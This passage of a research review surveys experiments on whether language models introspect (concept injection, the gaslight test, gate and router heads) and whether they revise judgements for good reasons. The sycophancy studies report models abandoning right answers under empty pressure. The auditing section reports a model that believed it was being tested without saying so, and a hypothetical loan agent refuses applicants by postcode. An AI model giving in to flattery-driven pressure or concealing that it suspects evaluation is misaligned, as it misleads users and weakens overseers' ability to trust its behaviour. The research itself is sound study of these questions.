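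Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to raise or lower their activations along a chosen direction, and the models had some success. Singh and colleagues object that a model could do this by writing about a suitable topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, reports a test that makes this harder. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word as they wrote.

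The match was closer when he told the models to think about aquariums than when he told them not to, but in most models it was above the level for unrelated words in both cases. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction, but telling the model "I often think about aquariums" had much less effect.

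This is good evidence that models can change their activations in response to instructions without changing their output. But as Lindsey points out, doing so may not require introspection. If you tell someone to imagine biting into a lemon, her mouth may water without her monitoring her salivary glands.

### Planting a concept

It is hard to check what a model says about its thoughts if nobody knows what they are. In *concept injection*, researchers solve this problem by adding a known pattern to the model's activations. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes it as a way of mapping AI's capacity for introspection. In Lindsey's main experiment, it works like this:

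1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a pattern for bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and that it may or may not receive one.
4. Add the pattern to the activations at the same layer, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
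5. Repeat the question without adding anything, to see how often the model gives a false alarm.

If $a_c$ is the activations for the concept, $\bar{a}$ is the average for other words, and $h$ is the activations of the running model, then

$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the pattern, $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection and $h'$ is the altered activations.

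Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be *accurate*, and it must be *grounded*, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must also influence the description *internally*, which rules out a model that notices it keeps writing about bread and infers that someone injected the concept. Finally, the description must come from a *metacognitive representation*, meaning that the model registers that it has a thought rather than just putting the thought into words. For example, a model that starts to write "I am thinking about" might finish with "love" only because someone had injected that concept, without having recognised its own state beforehand.

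Lindsey did not show directly that the models met this last criterion. He tried to require an extra step by asking whether they noticed an injected thought, since an impulse to say "bread" does not by itself produce the answer "yes".

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract concepts, such as justice and betrayal.

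The model often failed in strange ways. After Lindsey injected "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was strong, the concept could take over its answer completely. With "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Detection also depended on whether the model knew about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

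Models that had only learned to predict text gave many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections. One possible explanation, from a reader comment on the LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms*, is that learning to predict the internet's many descriptions of people introspecting trains a model in acting, not introspection. Something in Anthropic's later training seems to have made detection possible, or at least made the models use an ability they already had.

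### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about its reasons. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The answer was usually that it was an accident.

Next, he injected the pattern for bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model became much more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the forced answer, did not have this effect. So the model was using activations from before the answer, not just rereading the conversation and working out what it would probably have said.

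The model may be checking its earlier intentions, as Lindsey suggests. An alternative, first-order explanation is that the injection made the sentence seem related to bread, which made "bread" a sensible reply. A model that judges whether a reply fits its context would accept the word without representing any intention.

After accepting the word, the model also made up an explanation of why it had come to mind. This resembles choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Even if the model was consulting a record of what it had been about to say, it could not reliably explain why.

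### Detection that does not reach the answer

Lindsey kept injecting the concept while the model answered, so the model might have been responding to a continuing disturbance. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by injecting a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation. They had written that part in advance, so the text was the same with and without an injection. They then stopped injecting and asked the model whether it detected an injection in its earlier message. To answer correctly, the model had to use traces the injection had left in the stored activations.

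When asked a simple question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a language model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results. This raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 per cent after an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also calculated what the model would have answered if each layer in turn had been the last. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100 per cent, but it dropped sharply in the last few layers. The model therefore had information about the injection that it mostly left out of its answers. Human feedback during training may have discouraged it from claiming unusual abilities, though they did not test this.

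The prompts affected the results in ways that are hard to explain. The model was most accurate, at 84 per cent, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added a page of meaningless filler text. It did about as well when they wrongly told it that they had changed its weights as when they correctly described the injection. In another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document *reduced* accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, mostly because the model now reported injections that hadn't happened.

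Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether Qwen carried information about *which* of nine concepts they had injected. They measured this information in bits: perfect identification would provide about 3.17, and random guessing would provide none. With the best prompt, a late layer provided 1.66 bits. That layer nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

They conclude that the model can report on an injected concept, but they do not claim that it monitors its own states. The concept may persist in the activations until later processing uses it to answer the question. Similarly, someone with a song stuck in her head might pick its title from a list without having noticed that the song was stuck there.

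### Noticing something odd without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7 per cent of the trials in which it gave a coherent answer, but named the right concept in only 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

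When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had detected part of the injected concept's content, their wrong guesses should instead have been related to it, such as "flour" for bread.

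Lederman and Mahowald also changed the model's acknowledgement of the instructions from "Ok." to the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." This hint raised Qwen's correct identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model answered, it named the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects from an internal signal that something has happened, and that the continuing injection then makes it more likely to say the right word.

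Detecting something odd about a decision and then guessing why has been compared with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their judgements. If a bank's agent did this with a refusal, it would probably blame the applicant's income.

The results from *Latent Introspection* do not quite fit this account, because a model that detected only oddness could not have picked the right concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the results show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. In their experiments, the prompt that yielded the most information about which concept they had injected was one under which the model could not tell whether they had injected anything.

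### Whether the injection causes the report directly

Injecting a concept into a model might make it say "yes" to any question, so a "yes" to a question about injected thoughts would not show that it had detected one. Lindsey checked for this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar test to open models and concludes that the models do not meet its conditions for introspection.

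Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections barely affected a model's answers to simple questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. But on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. A question about injected thoughts is probably more like the one about snakes, since models have little experience answering it.

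Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen questions that were more like the introspection question. At many layers, injecting a concept made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the layers where this did not happen, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it agreed with any of these other claims, so a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions does not explain the whole effect, though it probably explains a large part of it.

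In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model, random patterns of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The model was therefore not just responding to the size of the change, as the engineer's rule would. But a model following a more sophisticated rule could respond to meaningful patterns that do not belong in the conversation and still not represent them as its own states.

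### The gaslight test

Lindsey compared trials with an injection and trials in which nothing happened. A model could distinguish these by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they changed the prompt instead of the activations. They told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and that everything it wanted to say related to it. The two explanations now make different predictions:

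| What the researchers do | A model that detects anything unusual | A model that detects changes to its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | reports no injection | reports no injection |
| Inject "sushi" | reports an injection | reports an injection |
| Tell it that it is obsessed with sushi | reports an injection | reports no injection |

When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could report only an injection or nothing unusual, they had few false alarms on normal trials and detected a fair number of injections, much like Claude. But they also often reported an injection when the researchers had only told them about an obsession.

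Singh and colleagues then asked the models whether there had been an injection, a manipulation of the prompt, or neither. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered "neither". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two options but failed with three.

This is strong evidence that these models' reports do not specifically track interference with their activations. It is weaker evidence that the models have no access to their states, because an instruction to be obsessed with sushi also changes a model's activations. A woman may know that she is anxious without knowing whether coffee or tomorrow's exam is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could represent its own state and be wrong about its cause. They also accept that a model could pass their test without any second-order representation, by learning what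 injections typically look like.

The gaslight test shows that detecting an injection, which looked like the best evidence that models can introspect, has a simpler explanation. It doesn't show that models cannot introspect, because the researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they think developers could probably train models to pass.

### Tracing how a model detects an injection

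If behavior cannot distinguish these explanations, researchers have to look at how the model produces its report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a study that did this in Gemma 3 27B. Some features make the model deny an injection by default, and others suppress this denial when they detect evidence of one. When the researchers removed activation patterns associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Gemma may therefore often have had evidence of an injection but denied it for the same reason that it refuses some requests.

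Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that is harder to pass by always saying "yes". They showed a model ten labelled words or pieces of words, and injected a concept into the activations at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so it couldn't get clues from anything it had already written.

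Three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten positions. Two of them also correctly answered "none" in nearly 90 per cent of trials without an injection, but the third, a Llama model, did so in only 63 per cent. The researchers had selected concepts that each model could locate well in earlier trials, so these scores would probably be lower for randomly chosen concepts.

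Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. 32 "gate heads", at most about 4 per cent of the heads in each model, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' output with what those heads had produced in a run without an injection, the model was much more likely to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the right position. When they made the router heads attend to a different position, the model usually reported that position.

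These results are hard to explain as a general tendency to say "yes". They also count against a rule based on the size of the injected pattern, because the models located random patterns of the same size less often than chance when Zou and colleagues injected them. The models also did poorly when the researchers put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting it, so they were not just looking for an odd word.

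But a mechanism that finds an altered position might not represent it as part of the model's own processing. Zou and colleagues compare the router heads with heads that retrieve a particular fact from a long document. If both work in roughly the same way, Singh and colleagues would see no reason to call one of them introspective. It would also help to know whether the gate heads respond to other abnormalities, and whether the model uses their output for anything besides answering the researchers' question.

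Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on an internal change, does not come from reading the text, and is not a direct translation of the change into words. This is a reasonable definition, and their models probably introspect a little under it. But this does not establish that the models represent their own states in the stronger sense that Singh and colleagues have in mind.

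For the review *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested whether factors other than introspection could explain the results. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Because outsiders cannot examine the most promising models, which belong to the leading companies, he thinks researchers inside those companies should have to show that their models really are different.

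His conclusion seems right for now. The experiments show that information about an injected concept can affect what a model reports without passing through its text, but not that the model represents this information *as* information about itself. The conclusion could change quickly, since the models in the published experiments are much less capable than today's best models.

### From a planted concept to a reason

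Even a model that detected every injected concept might be unable to identify the reasons for its decisions. For example, the concept of a postcode is probably active in the bank's agent whenever it reads an application, whether or not the postcode affects the decision.

The mechanism that detects injected thoughts may also be badly suited to finding an agent's reasons. An injected thought about bread stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation. But an agent that has learned to mark down applicants from certain postcodes does so routinely, so nothing about its processing would seem unusual. A loan officer with a long-standing prejudice may have the same problem, because her distrust of an applicant feels like ordinary good judgement.

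An agent with no internal access to its reasons can still learn about them by reading its own outputs, including its reasoning trace. For example, it can notice that it keeps refusing people from the same part of town. This works only if the pattern is visible in what it reads.

A model can also rely on stored self-knowledge, as some models did when they reported the preferences that researchers had given them. But this knowledge may be wrong or out of date. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that leading models often know their family but not their version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 estimated that they were about equally capable. The models barely changed their views of themselves even when they could search the web and test their own abilities. Variengien suggests that these views come more from texts about earlier models than from the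 models' own behavior.

Finally, an auditor could help the agent by telling it what happened when she changed the postcode, or its developer could give it a description of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool for describing activations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. If the bank's agent learned from a similar tool that it was treating a postcode as a warning sign, it could check whether this had changed its decision and judge whether it should have.

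## Changing a judgement because its reason was bad

Suppose the bank's agent refuses an application because of the applicant's postcode, then approves it after an auditor points this out. The agent might have approved it just as readily if the auditor had written only "I disagree".

An agent *revises a judgement for a reason* when it changes the judgement because it has found that the judgement rested on a bad consideration. An agent that only changes its output after new input doesn't meet this condition.

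Imagine that two agents have each refused 100 applicants, 40 because of their postcodes and 60 because their incomes really were too low. All 100 applicants complain. The first agent approves everyone, which corrects 40 mistakes and creates 60 new ones. The second approves only the 40. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) separates these two kinds of change with two rates:

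$$\alpha_{\text{cor}} = P(\text{right afterwards} \mid \text{wrong at first}), \qquad \alpha_{\text{adv}} = P(\text{wrong afterwards} \mid \text{right at first})$$

The first agent scores 1 on both, and the second scores 1 and 0. An agent that ignored every complaint would score 0 on both. Even the second agent may not have revised anything for a reason, because it could have decided each application again without considering why it had refused the first time. These rates can show that an agent gives in to complaints too easily, but a good score doesn't prove that it reflects on its reasons.

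### Being answerable for a belief

Rousse thinks that revision of this kind belongs to a wider ability, which he calls epistemic answerability. To be answerable for what it believes, a subject must be able to guide itself by the norms of a practice, such as lending, and to form commitments about what is so. It must also be able to do four things with those commitments. Suppose the agent concludes from a blurred form that an applicant earns £13,000:

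1. *Hold the commitment over time.* The agent still treats £13,000 as its view when it reaches the next document.
2. *Register conflict.* It notices that a bank statement showing £31,000 a year contradicts this view.
3. *Revise on error.* It withdraws the lower figure because that figure was wrong.
4. *Give an account.* If someone asks, it can explain what it believed and why it changed its mind.

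The third ability is the hardest to identify from outside. Rousse points out that a system could notice an inconsistency and resolve it in whichever way was convenient, for example by deciding that the bank statement must belong to someone else, so he also requires that the system be motivated to get things right. He distinguishes *causal updating*, in which new input changes a system's state, from *normative revision*, in which the system gives up a claim because the world has shown it to be false. Rousse thinks a model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" is only producing a reply that suits the conversation.

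He says that current language models "clearly fail" to be answerable. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, and whatever they learn in one conversation is normally gone in the next. They also often accept a correction even when their original answer was right, a tendency that training on human feedback encourages.

The point about memory matters more for responsibility than for reflection. An agent that forgot everything at midnight could still notice at noon that its reason for a decision was bad and reverse the decision, though it would be odd to blame it the next day. A harness can also save an agent's conclusions to a file. Rousse's other complaint, that models accept every correction, would be more damaging if true, because an agent that accepts every correction isn't judging any of them. Researchers can test whether models accept bad corrections as readily as good ones.

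### Empty pressure and real evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared how four small open models responded to pressure and to evidence. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When a model answered wrongly, the researchers gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. In another condition, they presented the same note as the user's opinion. The table shows average percentages across the four sets of questions.

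| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models corrected the most mistakes when they saw evidence, but they abandoned right answers even more often when they saw no evidence. Qwen3-8B was much better at distinguishing the two situations. All four models corrected fewer mistakes when the note was presented as a user's opinion. Some drop is reasonable, since a reference note is usually more reliable than a stranger's opinion.

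Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then abandoned right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers after a reference note 53.7 points less often. Training the models both to resist pressure and to accept corrections reduced this problem but did not remove it. They also found that many of the same parts of the network drive both kinds of answer change. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) similarly treats yielding and resisting in moral judgements as two expressions of one mechanism for updating beliefs.

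A shared mechanism is a fault if it responds to the wrong thing, but sharing alone doesn't make it one, since a juror uses the same abilities to follow good and bad arguments. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the pressure included a wrong answer, and the evidence would often have included the right one. A model that adopted the last answer it read would therefore have abandoned many right answers and corrected many wrong ones.

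*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this by separating the claim that an answer is wrong from the offer of a different answer. Open models answered short factual questions. When a user said only "I think that's wrong", right answers became unstable but wrong answers almost never improved. When the user supplied the right answer, the models corrected many mistakes, whether or not the user also said the original answer was wrong. A plausible wrong answer misled them in the same way. On two of the question sets, Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B usually copied the user's answer word for word when they corrected a mistake.

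Tran also gave models a retrieved sentence as evidence about questions they kept getting wrong. The models corrected 67 to 76 per cent of these mistakes when the sentence contained the right answer, and at most 12 per cent when it didn't. This fits the idea that the models simply adopted an answer from the sentence. But a sentence that contains the answer is usually better evidence too, and a model might recognise a name that it had failed to recall. The questions were also about isolated facts, which leave little room for reasoning.

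### Arguments for wrong answers

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) used arguments without social pressure. Seven models wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. A model then answered the question in a fresh session. If it was right, the researchers told it that "this reasoning supports another choice as correct", showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option, and asked again.

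Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3 per cent of its right answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 23.4 per cent, and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5 per cent. On average, one-sentence arguments persuaded the models to do this about as often as ten-sentence ones (48.4 and 50.2 per cent of the time). A clever argument for a false conclusion could reasonably change a person's mind, but it is harder to see why a single sentence should do so as often as a detailed case. The researchers had turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, so these figures may overstate how often the models would abandon right answers in ordinary use.

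Nikeghbal and colleagues also told each model, truthfully, that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. Every model then changed its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 in one case. But each model had also produced the answer it was giving up, so having written the argument was no reason to prefer it.

Models sometimes recognise that an argument is bad and accept it anyway. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested models both when a user challenged their answer and when they saw the two arguments side by side. They often deferred to the user even when they could pick out the right answer in the side-by-side comparison. So a model may be able to assess a reason but not use that assessment when deciding whether to change its answer.

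### What one flip rate hides

Newer models are harder to move, but they differ in what moves them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already answered a question, added one line from the user, and asked for an answer again. In a control, they deleted the user's line and kept everything else. The control matters because a model may change its answer just because someone asks twice. They measured the effect of the user's line as

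$$\Delta = \text{share of answers changed with the line} - \text{share changed without it}$$

In one set of questions, models judged whether the actions in 240 short stories were morally wrong. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. A mild challenge that offered no opinion raised the rate by only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, raising the rate by 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the opinion. The models' ranking by how easily opinions moved them was almost unrelated to their ranking by how easily challenges did.

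Claude Opus 5 kept its judgement under both kinds of pressure, so Rousse's claim that models are "extraordinarily easy to push around" does not hold for every model. But none of the user's lines contained an argument, so a model that ignores every objection, however good, would also have kept its judgement.

Huang and Zhang also checked whether a written rationale makes a model stick to its verdict. They placed the model's verdict in the conversation, either alone or with the model's own reasoning. Adding the reasoning reduced the effect of the user's opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, produced much of the same reduction. The content of the reasons therefore seems to have done little to make the models keep their verdicts.

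When pressed on arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing any working. The rate of changed answers alone would not distinguish these behaviors.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) contains a small experiment that comes closer to comparing pressure with criticism of a reason. GPT-5.2 abandoned four of its 20 right answers when asked "Are you sure?", but none when given criticism of the structure of its reasoning that didn't suggest the answer was wrong. An agent that revises for reasons should behave like this, but four answers are too few to establish much.

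When models do reverse a judgement, their explanations often don't say what was wrong with the old reason. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) studied models that judge other responses. An appeal to authority reversed 74 per cent of their verdicts. In tests with a different kind of challenge, explanations given before and after a reversal had an average overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Arguments for opposite verdicts will use different words, so low overlap proves little by itself. But someone who had found a flaw in their earlier reasoning would probably mention it. A judge that only argued for the new verdict would fail Rousse's requirement to give an account of the change.

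People's changes of mind are also an imperfect standard. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether replies to a post would change the view it expressed, and their judgements agreed only slightly with people's. The models therefore responded to different things than people did, but the people may sometimes have found bad arguments persuasive.

### Correcting oneself without outside help

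An agent that can correct its mistakes only when someone points them out depends on having a good critic. According to Tran's summary, Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models rarely improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. Tran's own results for small models are similar. Qwen2.5-7B left 81 wrong answers uncorrected when asked once to answer again. Further requests in the same conversation fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none.

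Reasoning traces are full of phrases such as "wait, let me check", but in one study of mathematics problems, models' reflection rarely changed their answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of problems. They counted as reflection whatever a model wrote between one possible answer and the next. More than 90 per cent of these passages left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models wrote between 17 and 48 per cent of their text after their first answer, but this raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

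The 90 per cent figure is partly what good checking would produce. If a model's first answer is right 80 times out of 100, even a perfect checker will confirm it 80 times. But the models also confirmed many wrong answers, and they checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Kang and colleagues' method also misses any mistake that a model corrects before it reaches its first answer, for instance by abandoning an approach that isn't working.

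Kang and colleagues then trained two other models on traces with different amounts of checking. The models trained on the most checking were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the least. Almost all of this gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 points came from correcting wrong answers. Training on text that looks reflective can therefore make a model better at mathematics without making it much better at revising its answers.

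d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in a trace. They collected over a million traces, most of them from small models during training, on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6.3 per cent contained a clear change of approach. On mathematics, their smallest model was right in 14.4 per cent of the traces with such a change and 32.7 per cent of those without one.

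This doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model is more likely to start again when a problem is hard or an attempt is going badly. When the researchers allowed for differences between problems, changing approach was still associated with a lower chance of success, by about 8 percentage points. But an attempt that had already gone wrong could still lead to both the change and the wrong answer.

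They also made the model reconsider by adding "Wait, we need to reconsider" after its first attempt. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The model turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The added sentence contained no information about the problem, so the model must have found the corrections itself, though some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. Almost a third of the changes in correctness were for the worse, so the model was far from reliable at telling when its first answer had been right.

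Mathematics can provide a clear example of revision for a reason. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, uses this to reach its answer, then notices the mistake and corrects both. If the written step really did produce the answer, the model has found the source of its answer, judged it false, and changed the answer because of that judgement. Such a mistake is easier to find than the influence of a postcode, because it is written down.

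These studies are good evidence that a model's reflective phrases can have little effect on its answer. They are weak evidence about how well today's best models check themselves, because the models studied are much less capable.

### Fleig-Goldstein's "meta-reflection"

Brendan Fleig-Goldstein proposes to judge an agent by what it does when its circumstances change. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026), he asks when an AI system is committed to a norm, such as a traffic law, strongly enough for people to hold it responsible. A commitment is more than a habit of conforming. A woman who is committed to eating no meat may sometimes lapse, provided that she accepts criticism and tries to do better. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs or intentions from a network's activations, so he looks for signs of commitment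 in behavior. He uses four terms:

- A *goal* is a standard set by the experimenter, such as making correct loan decisions. The system need not want to achieve it.
- The *environment* is the task and its setting, such as a pile of applications.
- A *strategy* is the pattern of choices that the system makes in the task.
- A *constraint* is any material fact about the system that makes it perform worse or work harder, such as a small memory or a misleading message in its input.

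A system is *resource-rational* if it uses the best strategy available to it under its constraints. If $S(C)$ is the set of strategies available under constraints $C$, and $V$ measures how well a strategy $s$ achieves goal $G$ in environment $E$, the best strategy is

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in S(C)} V(s, G, E)$$

*Meta-reflection* is the capacity to remain resource-rational when the constraints change, by switching strategy whenever the old one is no longer the best.

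Suppose the bank's agent has to decide 60 applications. A full check takes 6 minutes of computing time and gives the right decision 95 per cent of the time. A quick check takes 2 minutes and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the agent runs out of time, it guesses, and half of its guesses are right. The table shows the expected number of correct decisions.

| Time allowed | Full checks until time runs out | Quick checks only | Best strategy |
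|---|---|---|---|
| 360 minutes | 57 | 48 | 57 (60 full checks) |
| 240 minutes | 48 | 48 | 52.5 (30 full, 30 quick) |
| 120 minutes | 39 | 48 | 48 (60 quick checks) |

If the bank cuts the time from 360 minutes to 120, an agent that keeps doing full checks will get only 39 decisions right. An agent with meta-reflection will switch to quick checks and get 48 right, then switch back to full checks when the bank restores the time. Its performance falls when time is short, but it always does as well as its resources allow.

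Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for commitment to a norm. The commitment is absolute if the capacity is *unbounded*, meaning that it survives any change to the system's constraints. A *bounded* capacity survives only some changes, and the conditions under which it fails show how strong the commitment is. For example, someone who eats meat only when starving is more committed to veganism than someone who also eats it to please a host. But the theory doesn't rank the first person against someone who eats meat *only* to please a host, because neither set of conditions includes the other.

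### Whether a reactive system could have it

A reactive system could pass the loan test with one rule. For any time limit between 120 and 360 minutes, the best number of full checks is

$$\frac{\text{minutes} - 120}{4}$$

with quick checks for the other applications. At 240 minutes, this gives 30 full checks, as in the table. An engineer could build the formula into the agent, which would then use the best strategy at every time limit in that range without ever representing its strategy or asking whether it was a good one.

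Fleig-Goldstein accepts results like this. He counts a laptop that switches to low-battery mode as engaging in meta-reflection, and says a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it still made toast when unplugged and ordered bread when it ran out. He is willing to extend the idea to a stream that finds a new way downhill around an obstacle. He thinks these commitments are real but very weak, and that they don't make anything a responsible agent.

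So bounded meta-reflection cannot distinguish reflection from reactive computation. The formula would keep recommending quick checks even if the credit-record service failed and made them useless. An agent that coped with many changes its engineers had not foreseen would be better evidence of reflection, because its behaviour would be harder to explain by fixed rules. But it might still have found its new strategies by trial and error, without identifying what was wrong with the old ones.

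It is also doubtful that the capacity is enough for commitment in the ordinary sense. Fleig-Goldstein argues that commitment amounts to doing one's best, which a system does if it persists through difficulty and improves when it can. But an agent might avoid using postcodes only because the bank audits it. He replies to a similar example that a deceiver who recycles to look virtuous does have a bounded commitment to recycling, as part of a larger plan to deceive. This view may help predict what an agent will do. But to tell whether the agent rejects postcodes because they are a bad reason, we need to know which commitment explains the other.

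The claim that the capacity is *necessary* is more plausible, since an agent that gives up a norm at the first difficulty was never very committed to it. But suppose a loan officer cares deeply about careful decisions and is terrible at planning. When her manager halves her time, she keeps doing full checks and has to guess on the remaining applications. She seems to lack a skill rather than a commitment. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that her poor planning is a further constraint and that she would do better with training. This saves the claim only because almost any material fact can count as a constraint, which makes a bounded capacity easy to have.

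In Fleig-Goldstein's main example from language models, GPT-3 would say that 3 + 3 is 6 but might apologise and agree when a user told it the answer was 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. He treats the misleading message as a constraint, and GPT-4's resistance as a sign of a bounded commitment to norms of rationality. But a model that always repeated its first answer would also have kept to 6, so we would need to see whether GPT-4 gave up a wrong answer when a user corrected it. He gives a better example of failure, in which image generators asked for a room without an elephant draw one, apologise, and then draw another.

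*Nudgeability* (2026) tested something close to Fleig-Goldstein's criterion. It had models choose between solving a problem themselves and using a tool, then examined whether their changes of choice matched what they could solve without help. It concludes that reasoning models follow signals of confidence without tracking their own competence. By Fleig-Goldstein's standard, these models often switched strategy, but not to the better one.

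### What Reflection-Bench measures

The benchmark *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes a test of "meta-reflection", but it uses the word differently, defining reflection as a cycle of predicting, acting, noticing surprises and updating beliefs. Li, Wang and colleagues adapted seven tasks, most of them well-known psychological tests, and gave them to 16 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks test prediction, decision-making, detection of oddities, memory, counterfactual thinking, belief updating and meta-reflection.

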